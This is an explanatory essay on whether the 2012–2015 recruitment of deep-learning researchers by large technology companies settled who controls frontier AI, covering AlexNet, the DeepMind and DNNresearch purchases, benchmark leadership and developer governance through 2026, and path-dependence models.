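# Did the AI hiring of 2012–2015 determine who controls frontier AI?

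## What did the technology companies buy between 2012 and 2015?

Between 2012 and 2015 a few large technology companies, chiefly Google, Facebook (now Meta), Baidu and Microsoft, recruited many of the leading researchers in deep learning, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) behind today's chatbots and image generators. They hired some from universities and got others by buying start-ups, including DNNresearch of Toronto and DeepMind of London. The field was small then, and was best known for recognising objects in photographs and words in speech. It has since become the basis of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date and the work of building them. A handful of organisations now do that work, and the 2012–2015 hiring may have had quite different effects on how many there are and on which ones they are.

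### Neural networks, training and compute

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters or weights. To label a photograph, the network takes in the photograph as a list of pixel values. The first layer multiplies those values by its weights, adds up the products and applies a simple rule to each sum, such as setting negative sums to zero. The results become the input to the second layer, and so on, until the last layer produces a score for each possible label.

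An untrained network has random weights, so its scores are useless. To train it, researchers run labelled examples through it, measure how far its output is from the right answer, and shift every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. They repeat this across a large collection of examples. They calculate the shifts using backpropagation, which starts from the difference between the actual and desired output and adjusts the weights layer by layer, from the output back to the input (Hsu, 2025, *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*).

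Deep learning means training networks with many such layers. In *Deep learning*, a 2015 review in *Nature*, Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton described the layers as representing data at several levels of abstraction. For a photograph, the first layers might represent edges, later ones parts of objects, and the last ones whole objects. Nobody has to write a rule for what an ear looks like, because the weights come to encode it during training. In the older approach to image recognition, engineers designed the features by hand and a simpler algorithm used them to classify images.

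Researchers built simple neural networks in the late 1950s, but by the early 1970s most of the AI field had given up on them. Hinton and two colleagues revived interest in 1986 with papers on backpropagation, but for another quarter of a century neural networks could not consistently beat other methods. Hsu attributes this to a lack of large collections of data and cheap processing power. Training consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, and a machine can do many of those multiplications at once. Graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that draw three-dimensional scenes in video games, are good at this, and in 2007 the chipmaker Nvidia released CUDA, software that let programmers use them for other work. People in the field now say "compute" for the processing power used to train and run AI models, and for the chips and data centres that supply it.

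### AlexNet

The data came from ImageNet, a collection that Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University began assembling in 2006. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) puts it at over 14 million hand-labelled images in more than 20,000 categories. From 2010, an annual contest used about 1.2 million of the images in 1,000 categories, so that every team trained on the same pictures and faced the same test. The usual score was the top-5 error, the share of test images for which none of a system's five guesses matched the label on file. The contest allowed five guesses because a picture labelled "strawberry" may also contain an apple, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky and colleagues, 2014).

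The winning error was 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. In 2012 the graduate students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever and their supervisor Hinton, at the University of Toronto, entered a neural network that scored 16.4%. The runner-up, a University of Tokyo team using hand-designed features, scored 26.2%, slightly worse than the 2011 winner. The older methods had more or less stopped improving on this test when the neural network cut the winning error by over a third.

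*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) reports that the network, later known as AlexNet, had 60 million parameters. Building it did not require a large organisation. Krizhevsky trained it in his bedroom at his parents' house, on a computer with two Nvidia graphics cards of a kind that sold for about $500 each, and a training run took five to six days. Skill was scarcer than equipment. Hsu describes Krizhevsky as unusually good at getting performance out of GPUs; he had written his own code for them, and he spent about a year adjusting and retraining the network. But the cards' memory and the time the three researchers were willing to wait already limited the network's size, and their experiments suggested that faster chips would improve the results without any new ideas.

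Researchers outside Toronto also had this knowledge. In 2011 a network from Jürgen Schmidhuber's laboratory in Switzerland, also trained on GPUs, had won four image-recognition contests, but these used smaller datasets and did not persuade the wider field. Once the Toronto group published, others caught up fast. Russakovsky and colleagues report that the vast majority of 2013 entries used deep networks of the same type, and their results table shows that nine teams beat the previous year's winning score. Clarifai won in 2013 with an entry that lists one contributor, Matthew Zeiler. A Google team won in 2014 with an error rate of 6.7%, and the 2015 winner's rate of 3.57% was lower than the roughly 5% that *Introduction to Computer Vision* gives for a trained human.

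So no company could buy the method and keep it to itself. (Google did come to own the original AlexNet source code, which it and Hsu's museum released in 2025 after five years of negotiation.) But a company could buy the time of the few people who might find the next improvement. Bengio, of the University of Montreal, estimated in MIT Technology Review's *Is Google Cornering the Market on Deep Learning?* (2014) that there were about 50 deep-learning experts worldwide, many of them still graduate students. The machine-learning researcher Mikio Braun guessed at the low hundreds in a blog post from the same month, *What is going on with DeepMind and Google?* They probably defined "expert" differently. By either estimate, one purchase could bring in a noticeable share of the field.

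### The hires and purchases

First-hand announcements exist for most of the main moves. The University of Toronto announced the sale of DNNresearch in *Google acquires U of T neural networks company* (2013). LeCun announced his move to Facebook in a post that Drobnis (2013) quoted in *Facebook creating new Research Lab in Artificial Intelligence*, and Baidu (2014) and OpenAI (2015) issued their own statements. Baidu, the leading Chinese search company, paid no purchase price because it hired Andrew Ng rather than buying a company, but MIT Technology Review reported that it planned to invest $300 million over five years in his new Silicon Valley laboratory and a development office on the same floor.

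The price of DeepMind is less certain. Google confirmed the purchase but declined to name a sum. *Google buys artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* (2014) cited reports of $400 million to $500 million, and *Google to buy artificial intelligence startup DeepMind* (Payne, 2014) quoted the technology site Re/code's figure of $400 million. The Guardian first printed $400 million, then changed it to £400 million, or $650 million. Someone probably confused the two currencies, since the number is the same in both, but this is a guess. Twelve years later, Reuters' *Google shakes up AI leadership, DeepMind CEO Hassabis new chief scientist* still gave a price of around $650 million.

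| Announced | Move | People | Reported money | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2013 | Google buys DNNresearch | Geoffrey Hinton, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever | Not disclosed | University of Toronto |
| December 2013 | Facebook opens an AI laboratory | Yann LeCun, as director | No purchase | Drobnis |
| January 2014 | Google buys DeepMind | Demis Hassabis and a staff of about 50 | $400 million to $650 million | Payne; The Guardian; Reuters |
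| May 2014 | Baidu hires a chief scientist | Andrew Ng | No purchase; $300 million planned for laboratory and office | Baidu; MIT Technology Review |
| December 2015 | OpenAI launches as a non-profit | Ilya Sutskever, from Google, as research director; Greg Brockman and others | $1 billion in pledges from donors | OpenAI |

Neither of the companies that Google bought had much to sell. DNNresearch, for which several companies had bid, was less than two years old. VatorNews could find no products on its website and concluded that the deal was probably an acqui-hire, the purchase of a company mainly to employ its people. DeepMind had not released a product. It had published a paper in December 2013 on software that learned to play seven Atari video games from the screen pixels and outperformed an expert human at three of them. Braun thought the demonstration was impressive but close to what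 others had already published. He eventually accepted the price because it might secure 50 people of a very rare kind.

Bengio counted only about a dozen deep-learning experts among those 50. That works out to about $33 million per expert if the price was $400 million, or about $54 million if it was $650 million. The money went to DeepMind's shareholders rather than into salaries, and it bought more than the experts, so these figures measure only what a buyer would pay to get such a group all at once.

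Two of the people in the table had previously worked for another company in it. Ng founded Google's deep-learning team, where he helped build a network that learned to recognise cats from YouTube videos, according to *China's Baidu scores artificial-intelligence coup* (2014). He then moved to Baidu, Google's Chinese counterpart. Sutskever left Google less than three years after it bought his company, to lead research at OpenAI, whose founders wanted a counterweight to the large companies. An acqui-hire brings people into the buyer's company, but they can still resign.

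### What the buyers wanted and what the researchers gained

The companies mostly wanted better versions of products they already had. By early 2013 neural networks had helped cut the error rate of Google's voice recognition by 25%, according to a Wired report that MacSurfer carried. Google also wanted its search engine to interpret the meaning of queries. *Google buys machine learning startup* (2013) gives the example of a spoken search for "laptops running Windows", which a machine has to interpret as a question about software. Kopytoff (2014) wrote in *For Google, a leg up in the artificial intelligence arms race* that Google hoped to use DeepMind to predict what people wanted before they asked. *Facebook joins NYU in artificial intelligence lab* (2013) reported that Facebook, which had more than a billion members, planned to have its new laboratory extract knowledge from very large data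 sets. Baidu listed image search, speech, translation and matching advertisements to users. In *China's Baidu scores artificial-intelligence coup*, Whit Andrews, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, gave a common reason: the search companies had run out of ways to improve on typing keywords into a box.

In his post, LeCun described major advances in AI as a long-term goal, and DeepMind said it aimed to develop computers that think like humans. In January 2014, MIT Technology Review asked what the first company with a true AI would do with the power. Bengio replied that industry wanted to apply deep learning to its own tasks, which were still far from AI. The general-purpose models over which people now contest control did not yet exist. If the hiring did settle who would control them, hardly any of the buyers can have been paying for that.

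Pay was the obvious gain for the researchers. Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, compared deep-learning experts' seven-figure salaries with those of some first-year NFL quarterbacks. But many researchers did not have to choose between a company and a university. Hinton divided his time between Google and Toronto, LeCun stayed on part-time as a professor at New York University, and Ng went on leave from Stanford. Of the three scientists whom MIT Technology Review counted among the originators of deep learning, only Bengio had turned industry down. He said he did not think ten times the salary would make him happier, and he valued being able to choose his own long-term problems. He was also planning to train 15 graduate students instead of four, partly because companies running out of recruits had started to send him grants.

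Universities found it harder to match the companies' data and computers. Peter Norvig, a director of research at Google, told MIT Technology Review that the company could offer computing resources and headcount, and that anyone there who needed a copy of the web would find one "sitting around". Hinton had spent several months at Google in the summer of 2012 and knew what it could offer. According to Norvig, Google told Hinton that it liked his work and asked, "Would you like to run models that are 100 times bigger than anyone else's?" Norvig was speaking for the buyer and had good reason to say the move was about science rather than money. But Hinton, whose group had won the ImageNet contest only months earlier using two graphics cards in a bedroom, gave much the same explanation at the time. He said he was going to Google to "see what we can do with very large-scale computation".

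Some people argue that the companies that hired these researchers early gained a lead that everything later was built on, so the hiring decided who controls frontier AI today. Others argue that compute is so expensive that a few rich organisations would have ended up in control no matter who employed the researchers in 2015.

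## Who controls frontier AI at the end of 2026?

To judge what the 2012–2015 hiring led to, we need to know how many developers are at the frontier now, which ones they are, and who controls them. Test scores show fairly well which developers are at the frontier. Determining who controls them requires company filings, which not every developer has published.

### Who has held the lead

The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from more than 50 benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). A model sets a record if it scores higher than every earlier model. Epoch AI's published scores contain 18 records between the release of GPT-4 in March 2023 and that of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. OpenAI set 13 of them, Anthropic three, and Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, two.

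Counting the days between release dates, OpenAI held the top score for about 1,020 of the 1,183 days, or 86% of the time. Anthropic held it for 124 days and Google for 39. GPT-4 led for 352 days, but no later model has led for as long as 100, and the median lead has been about seven weeks. In eight of the 17 changes of top model, OpenAI replaced its own model. The other nine moved the lead to a different developer.

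Some of the leads were too small to mean much. Claude 3 Opus, the Anthropic model that ended GPT-4's long lead, scored only 0.3 points higher, though each score was uncertain by several points. Epoch also recalculates old scores as new results come in, and two of its tables differ on whether Claude Fable 5 ever passed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro.

OpenAI and Anthropic have held the lead between them since June. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took it, and by late October it shared first place with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on 9 November, five points above Astra. About a week later OpenAI had a new version of Astra that matched it, according to the blogger Zvi in *AI #195*.

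Google is close behind on this index, where its Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 in October. Google also briefly led the rival Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. Zvi noted in *AI #192* that Gemini 4 Carbon had reached the top there before the public could use it, and PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* then reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had overtaken it. The other developers were further back. Meta's and xAI's July 2026 models had ECI scores that the leaders had passed seven months earlier, and the best Chinese model of that month, Kimi K3, was a little over four months behind.

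### A small club with a changing leader

None of the three leading developers has a monopoly, so none can count on keeping its customers if it raises its prices or keeps its best model to itself. Those customers can switch to a rival whose model is a few weeks behind. A leader that pauses for two months, even to test a model properly, will probably lose its lead. Nor can any of the three decide alone what the industry builds, since the other two can go ahead without it.

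The difference is smaller for everyone outside the club. They can choose between suppliers, but they have no more say over what the suppliers build. Frequent changes of leader are also weak evidence of how hard it is to become a fourth member.

Economists have described the frontier AI market both as competitive and as dominated by two companies. Jason Furman, who chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers under Barack Obama, wrote that "the leading edge of A.I. has become fiercely competitive" while other industries had consolidated. Noah Smith quotes him in Noahpinion's *What if a few AI companies end up with all the money*. Smith had wondered whether AI would become an important business with thin profits, like airlines or solar power. By the time Anthropic delayed the wide release of its Mythos model, he thought Anthropic and OpenAI dominated the market and Meta and xAI could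 not keep up.

Smith based his argument on cybersecurity. If attackers use a very capable model, defenders need one at least as good, so neither side can afford to economise. Banks and software companies would then pay almost any price for the best model. He expected the same in other contests, such as litigation, financial trading and fraud prevention, and he expected the profits to go to the few companies with the best models.

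Later evidence supports only part of this. In a test described by Bogaart and colleagues, GLM 5.3, an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run), broke into six recent versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each but failed against Chrome. So attackers can do damage without buying from either company. But Mantell and Stewart put the best open-weight models six to seven months behind the best closed ones on cybersecurity. Defenders who pay for the top model therefore get a head start of about half a year, which may still be worth a lot to a bank.

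OpenAI and Anthropic have set every ECI record since December 2025, as Smith would have predicted. But he wrote before Gemini 4, and Google's recovery makes "duopoly" look premature. Furman's description still fits too, because two or three companies can compete fiercely. The two readings differ mostly on whether the competition will last and who will keep the profits, neither of which can be determined from test scores.

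### Four kinds of control

In November 2026 OpenAI limited GPT-6 Cyber, a model that had found 81 previously unknown serious flaws in Firefox, to security customers it had approved. Control of a frontier developer means the power to make decisions like that one, and it can come from several sources. Whoever has enough votes or board seats can dismiss the managers. Investors can refuse to provide more capital. Compute suppliers limit how large a model the developer can train. Staff can resign, which is a serious threat when few other people can do their jobs.

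| Developer | Votes and board | Capital | Compute supply | Who leads the staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A non-profit foundation appoints the board | Private investors, including Microsoft | Microsoft and other cloud companies | Sam Altman and Greg Brockman |
| Anthropic | Seven founders have 50.1% of votes; a trust elects four of seven directors | Public shareholders, Amazon, Google and others | Amazon, Google and Microsoft | The seven founders |
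| Google | Larry Page and Sergey Brin have just over half of the votes in Alphabet, the parent company | Its own profits | Its own data centres and chips | Demis Hassabis |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg has a majority of votes | Its own profits | Mostly its own data centres, with chips from Nvidia and others | Executives under Zuckerberg |
| xAI, part of SpaceX | Elon Musk | Public shareholders and Musk | Its own data centres, with Nvidia chips | Executives under Musk |

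Anthropic's arrangements are the easiest to check, because it had to publish a prospectus before its shares began trading on 19 November 2026. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, the seven founders own a company, Founder LLC, that holds a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, and each founder has one vote on how to use it. The public's shares have the other 49.9%. The prospectus credits the founders with about 1.7 billion ordinary shares, including some options and proxies. At the offer price that is roughly a tenth of the company, so the founders' share of the votes is about five times their share of the company.

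But the founders cannot choose most of the board. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The founders' votes decide the other three seats, as KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains. On paper, the trustees could therefore replace the chief executive against the founders' wishes, though it is unclear whether they would.

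The founders' power can also end. If fewer than three of them remain in Founder LLC for 90 days in a row, a 450-day transition begins, after which the special share disappears, according to International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. KSL adds that the directors would then serve staggered three-year terms, so a new owner could replace them only slowly.

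OpenAI has published much less. It said in June 2026 that it had confidentially submitted the same kind of registration document, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. It later ruled out a 2026 listing, according to The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026). Its president, Greg Brockman, said in November that it would probably be ready to list in 2027, according to UA.News' *OpenAI may be ready for IPO in 2027, Brockman says*. The main public facts date from its restructuring in October 2025, which left the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit, with about 26% of the shares and the right to appoint and remove the operating company's directors. Microsoft was left with about 27% of the shares and no such right.

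People without shares or board seats can still have a lot of influence. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023, but he returned within days, after most of the employees threatened to leave. Anthropic began when a group of OpenAI's leaders resigned. Musk sued to have Altman removed, but in 2026 a jury found that he had waited too long to sue, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk*.

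At the remaining three companies, founders' votes decide most questions. Page and Brin hold Alphabet shares that carry ten votes each. Zuckerberg had about three-fifths of Meta's votes in 2025. That figure may be out of date because, according to a headline published beside Fortune's *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (2026), Meta created a new class of stock after he told directors he might leave California. SpaceX, which now includes xAI, sold shares to the public in June 2026, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reported that the sale concentrated power with Musk.

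Eleven people can win an ordinary shareholder vote at four of the five developers, if Musk is counted as SpaceX's controlling shareholder. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that AI's future still depends on "a remarkably small group of powerful tech figures". Hinton, LeCun, Ng, Sutskever and Hassabis, the best-known scientists in the 2012–2015 moves, are not among the 11, although some of Anthropic's founders worked at Google or Baidu early in their careers. Hassabis has a different kind of power because he leads Google's AI research.

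### What the cloud companies have

A developer without its own data centres has to rent compute. The companies that rent it out are also among the few that can afford to finance a frontier developer, so the same company is often both supplier and investor. Microsoft and OpenAI made the first large deal of this kind in 2019.

In January 2025 the staff of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, published *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*. The study covered Microsoft's deals with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. The staff found that the cloud companies had received large stakes, some rights to a share of revenue, and, to varying degrees, rights of consultation, control and exclusivity. The developers had to spend much of the money they received on the investor's cloud.

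The staff saw three possible dangers: the deals could make it harder for other developers to get compute and engineers, make it costly for OpenAI or Anthropic to change suppliers, and give the cloud companies technical and business information that their competitors did not have. The study examined contracts and did not accuse anyone of breaking the law.

In the 2025 restructuring, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's new computing contracts, and OpenAI promised in return to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. OpenAI has since raised more money from other investors, which has probably reduced Microsoft's percentage stake.

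Anthropic's deals with Amazon have grown much larger. Amazon invested $8.0 billion between 2023 and 2025 through notes that are converting into non-voting stock, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, which draws on Amazon's quarterly report. In a further deal in April 2026, Amazon promised up to $25 billion more and Anthropic promised to spend over $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years, according to the investment firm InterCapital. Part of Amazon's support is a credit facility that lets Anthropic borrow more as Amazon delivers the computing capacity Anthropic is paying for.

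The sizes of the stakes in Anthropic are less certain. In June 2026 Fortune cited estimates that put Amazon's stake at a mid-to-high-teens percentage. The finance site Parameter puts Google's at about 14%, and reports that Google pledged to invest up to $40 billion and Anthropic promised to spend $200 billion on Google's cloud over five years. Parameter is not a strong source, but The Tech Portal also reports that Amazon's and Google's stakes were each worth more than $100 billion at the offer price. In a smaller deal, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion and Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of Microsoft's computing capacity, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic taps IPO lawyers as it races towards listing ahead of OpenAI* (2025).

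On these figures, Anthropic has promised to spend about $3 with Amazon, $5 with Google and $6 with Microsoft for every dollar of each company's investment. The FTC staff had worried about investments that flowed back to the investor as cloud spending. At these ratios, most of the promised spending will have to come from sources other than these investments.

Anthropic's prospectus lists total commitments of about $895.4 billion, according to The Tech Portal, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Of that, $69.8 billion is due within 12 months, slightly more than four times the company's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The share sale raised $81.3 billion from the public and another $26 billion from AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC, which all design, make or rent out AI chips.

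### Is a developer with incumbent money independent?

Anthropic is independent of its backers if independence is measured by votes. Its strategic partners mostly hold shares without ordinary voting rights, and Amazon and Google cannot use those shares to outvote the founders or choose a director. This gives Anthropic more independence than DeepMind had after 2014, when Google owned the whole company.

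Anthropic's position on compute is weaker. If it wanted to do something its backers disliked, such as delaying a profitable model for a year, it could probably defy any one of them, because it buys from three competing cloud providers. The backers would also have a lot to lose from a fight. According to AllMind's account of Amazon's quarterly report, the value of Amazon's Anthropic preferred stock rose by $50.5 billion in a single quarter. But Anthropic could hardly defy all three and still train its next model, and one of them, Google, is a direct competitor. OpenAI has spread its computing contracts in much the same way and is probably in a similar position.

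Anthropic and OpenAI make their own decisions about models, within limits that their suppliers could tighten. They are therefore neither simple proof that newcomers can beat the incumbents nor branches of Google and Microsoft. Two of Anthropic's most important suppliers, Amazon and Nvidia, were not among the main recruiters of deep-learning researchers in 2012–2015. Amazon's leverage comes from its cloud business, and Nvidia's from its chips.

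## What would it mean for early hiring to have determined this?

The claim that the 2012–2015 hiring determined who controls frontier AI could mean any of three things. The company claim is that the hiring fixed which organisations lead. If so, Google would be worse off today had another bidder bought DNNresearch, and that bidder would be better off. The number claim is that the hiring fixed how few organisations lead. If so, there would be many more frontier developers today had the same researchers stayed in universities or spread across thirty companies. The people claim is that the hiring fixed which individuals lead, wherever they now work. For example, a researcher might have joined Google in 2014, learned to train large models there, and left to start a rival. That hire would have given Google no lasting lead, but it would still have affected who is in charge today.

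Any of these claims can be true while the other two are false. The claim about people needs the most care, because good laboratories hire able people, and able people tend to do well later. Many of today's leaders might have an early job at Google or Baidu on their CVs even if the job made no difference. Supporting this claim would require showing that other people would be in charge without those jobs.

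### How an early event can settle a later outcome

Economists call a process path-dependent if early events change its final outcome because later steps build on them. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, gave the best-known example, the typewriter keyboard layout. Christopher Sholes, who built an early typewriter, arrived at something close to QWERTY while trying to stop the typebars from clashing. At the start of the 1880s there were probably not many more than 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States. Rival makers soon sold typewriters that had no typebars to clash, some with a more sensible layout. But by the mid-1890s the industry was settling on QWERTY.

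David's explanation starts with touch typing, which people began learning on QWERTY machines in the late 1880s. A typist's skill was useful only on a matching keyboard. As more typists learned QWERTY, employers had more reason to buy QWERTY machines, which in turn gave more people a reason to learn QWERTY. Typists could not easily learn another layout, but manufacturers could cheaply change their keyboards, so the manufacturers adapted to the typists.

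The market for deep-learning researchers had some of the same features. A researcher with better computers gets better results, and a strong group attracts more recruits. But a deep-learning researcher can do the same work for any employer with enough GPUs, whereas a QWERTY typist was stuck with QWERTY. David mentions that typists could also take their skill to another employer, so businesses had little reason to pay for typing lessons. If portable skill was what was scarce in 2013, the early advantage belonged to the researchers more than to the companies, which fits the people claim better than the company claim.

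The economist W. Brian Arthur turned path dependence into a mathematical model in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983) and *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). Two technologies, A and B, compete for adopters who arrive one at a time in random order. Half prefer A and half prefer B, but each technology improves as more people adopt it. Suppose a lead of five adopters exactly offsets an adopter's own preference. At first everyone chooses their favourite, and A's lead over B moves up and down like a running count of heads minus tails. Once either technology is six adopters ahead, even people who prefer the other one choose it, and it wins every adopter from then on. Reaching that lead takes 36 adopters on average.

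An observer who knows everyone's preferences can predict that one technology will take the market, but not which one. Arthur notes that Alfred Marshall had found the same problem with firms whose costs fall as they grow, where the market goes to "whichever firm first gets a good start". Arthur attributed the outcome to "historical small events", by which he meant anything the observer doesn't know about, such as the order in which people arrive. Chance in this model therefore means missing information, and a historian who learns more may be able to explain some of it by ordinary causes. The prediction of a single winner also assumes that the benefits of adoption keep growing. If they stop growing, two technologies can share the market.

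### What one early win is worth

An urn model can be used to quantify the effect of an early success. The urn starts with one ball for firm A and one for firm B. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another ball for the same firm, and repeats this indefinitely. A ball could stand for a researcher, a contract or anything else that makes the next success easier.

Pemantle (2007), in *A survey of random processes with reinforcement*, gives the standard result that A's share of the balls settles to some value, and that before the first draw every value between 0 and 100% is equally likely. Suppose A wins the first draw, giving it two of the three balls. On the next draw its share rises to three quarters with probability 2/3 and falls to one half with probability 1/3, which averages two thirds again. Every later draw also leaves the average unchanged, so A's long-run share averages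 two thirds.

A's chance of finishing ahead is a little higher, at 3/4. A firm heading for an 80% share was twice as likely to win the first draw as a firm heading for 40%, so once A has won that draw, the probability of each possible final share for A is proportional to its size. On a graph, these probabilities form a triangle that rises from zero at the left, and the half where A finishes behind contains a quarter of the area. B therefore still overtakes A one time in four, so the first draw has a large influence on the outcome but doesn't determine it.

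The first draw matters less when the urn starts with more balls. With ten balls for each firm instead of one, winning the first draw gives A an average share of only 52% and a 59% chance of finishing ahead. The dozen deep-learning experts whom Bengio counted at DeepMind were a big part of the urn if the balls represent only such experts, but a small part if the balls also represent data centres, user data and profits, which Google and Facebook already had plenty of.

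In this urn, each firm's chance of winning a draw is proportional to its number of balls. Oliveira (2018), in *The Onset of Dominance in Balls-in-Bins Processes with Feedback*, studied urns in which being ahead helps more than this. For example, the chance might be proportional to the square of the number of balls, so that a firm with two balls is four times as likely to win as a firm with one. In such urns, one firm eventually gets every new ball.

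| After A wins the first draw | Chances proportional to balls | Chances proportional to balls squared |
|---|---|---|
| A wins the second draw | 67% | 80% |
| A finishes ahead | 75% | 88% |
| One firm ends up with over nine tenths | 20% | 100% |

Before the first draw, A and B have the same chance under either rule. With squares, anyone could predict that one firm will end up with nearly everything, but they could only guess which one. Similarly, compute could have made a small frontier inevitable even if the hiring determined which companies were in it.

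Oliveira also found that a clear leader can take a long time to emerge but then tends to stay. Once there are many balls and one firm has 52% of them, its share will almost certainly never fall to 51%. Frontier AI has not had such a stable leader recently, as the lead on Epoch's index has changed hands often. A test score doesn't measure the same thing as a share of the balls, but these changes are at least some evidence against the view that one company built an unassailable lead a decade ago.

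Real industries also differ from the urn model. *A Study of the Probability Distribution of the Balls in Bins Process* (2023) notes that they often have more than one very large participant, whereas the model would produce a single monopolist. The model also doesn't allow a researcher to leave one of the two existing firms and start a third, which is roughly what Sutskever did when he left Google for OpenAI.

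### Can rivals buy their way past an early lead?

*Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1995) argues that an early lead need not last if someone can profit by ending it. It uses Arthur's example in which the first adopter earns 10 from technology A and only 4 from technology B. B's payoff grows faster as more people adopt it, so B is the better choice if enough people do, but adopters who look only at their own immediate payoff all choose A. The paper turns the technologies into two sites competing for firms, with an owner for the land at each. If 100 firms will eventually come, the owner of site A can afford to spend up to 1,450 on attracting the early ones, and the owner of site B up to 2,090. B's owner can therefore outbid A's and recover the money later.

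Their historical case is home video. Sony began selling its Betamax recorder in April 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. In the summer of 1977, RCA brought out machines in the rival VHS format that recorded for four hours, twice as long as Betamax did at the time, and VHS was outselling Betamax within months. By 1984 every manufacturer except Sony had adopted VHS.

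This counts against the company claim, because a two-year head start helped little once buyers could get something they preferred. But one format still came to dominate the market, so the case gives no reason to expect concentration to go away when the early leader falls behind.

Liebowitz and Margolis were mainly attacking a stronger idea, that markets stay stuck with a product even when people know of a better one and could feasibly switch. They accept that early choices often have lasting effects, some harmless and others harmful in ways nobody could have foreseen. Those milder kinds of path dependence would be enough here, because the hiring could have put Google at the frontier whether or not another company would have been a better leader. David (1997), in *Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics*, replied that their classification of path dependence was of limited use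 for studying history, and Liebowitz and Margolis (2013) were still disputing the evidence in *The Troubled Path of the Lock-In Movement*.

Investors, cloud companies and ambitious researchers have a reason to end an early lead in AI, and they can pay for chips and salaries. Any advantage the early recruits gave their employers would therefore last only if it came from something a rival with enough money could not buy.

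### Talent, compute or luck

The argument that early hiring locked in control of frontier AI starts with the scarcity of experts. A company that hired a dozen of them got people who could choose the next problems, train new recruits and attract other researchers. Their results improved its products, the profits paid for more computers, and the computers helped attract more researchers. A company that started five years later had to recruit from groups whose members had little reason to leave. The first company could keep its advantage even after the original recruits left, as long as it kept their students, software and working methods.

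Others think that compute made concentration inevitable. A developer has to pay for training before it can sell anything, and training now costs so much that only a few organisations can pay for it. On this view, the researchers went where the computers were. Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, described his own career this way in a February 2026 podcast interview (transcribed in The Singju Post, 2026). He had meant to become a professor, but work on AI needed a lot of computing, and most of that was happening in industry. Google's offer to let Hinton run much bigger models also fits this view. If it is right, the economics that produced the concentration also led to the hiring, and preventing the hiring would have changed which organisations are at the frontier but hardly changed how many there are.

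Amodei also made the best-known case that things could easily have gone another way. In an interview, the Indian investor Nikhil Kamath asked him whether someone who had been on the way to becoming a teacher was the best person for the position he now held. Amodei said one way to read the question was that "there's a certain randomness to how a few people end up leading these companies". He added that he was at least somewhat uncomfortable with a concentration of power that had come about "almost overnight, almost by accident".

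Fortune reported him as saying that chance was part of the reason some AI companies had accumulated so much power. But his remark about randomness concerned which people lead, so it bears most directly on the people claim. Later in the same answer he described himself as trying to preserve a balance of power "against the natural grain of this technology", which suggests that he thinks AI tends towards concentration whoever is in charge. Together, his remarks are close to the urn with squares, since someone can hold both that the leaders emerged by luck and that there were always going to be few of them. They are weak evidence about what happened, because he was speaking off the cuff and a successful founder has reasons to sound modest.

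| | If talent locked in the leaders | If compute made concentration inevitable | If luck chose the leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomers | Few reach the frontier, and those that do recruit from the early groups | Any newcomer with enough money can join, but the total stays small | Some succeed while others with similar people and money fail |
| Departures | A company recovers from losing people if its organisation holds the advantage; otherwise the lead moves with them | Departures matter only if funding follows the people who leave | A single departure can change who leads, in a direction nobody could have predicted |
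| Spending | Rich companies without early recruits stay behind | The biggest spenders on compute lead | Companies that spend similar amounts end up far apart |

OpenAI and Anthropic fit all three columns. They are newcomers, both had founders who had worked for incumbents, and both have spent enormous sums. Cases in which a developer had talent or money but not both are more informative. A developer that reached the frontier with plenty of money and no connection to the early groups would count against lock-in through talent. A team of well-known researchers that caught up on a small budget would count against inevitability through compute. A company that recruited early, could afford the computers and still fell behind would also count against both.

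The claim about the number of frontier developers needs a different test, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the hiring. One test is to look at what happened once expertise became less scarce. If a shortage of researchers kept the number of developers low, that number should have grown as universities trained more people. If the cost of compute kept it low, it should have stayed low or fallen, however many people knew how to do the work.

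Contingency is the hardest of the three explanations to test because its supporters can attribute any surprise to luck. It is convincing only where talent and money together don't explain which developers succeeded.

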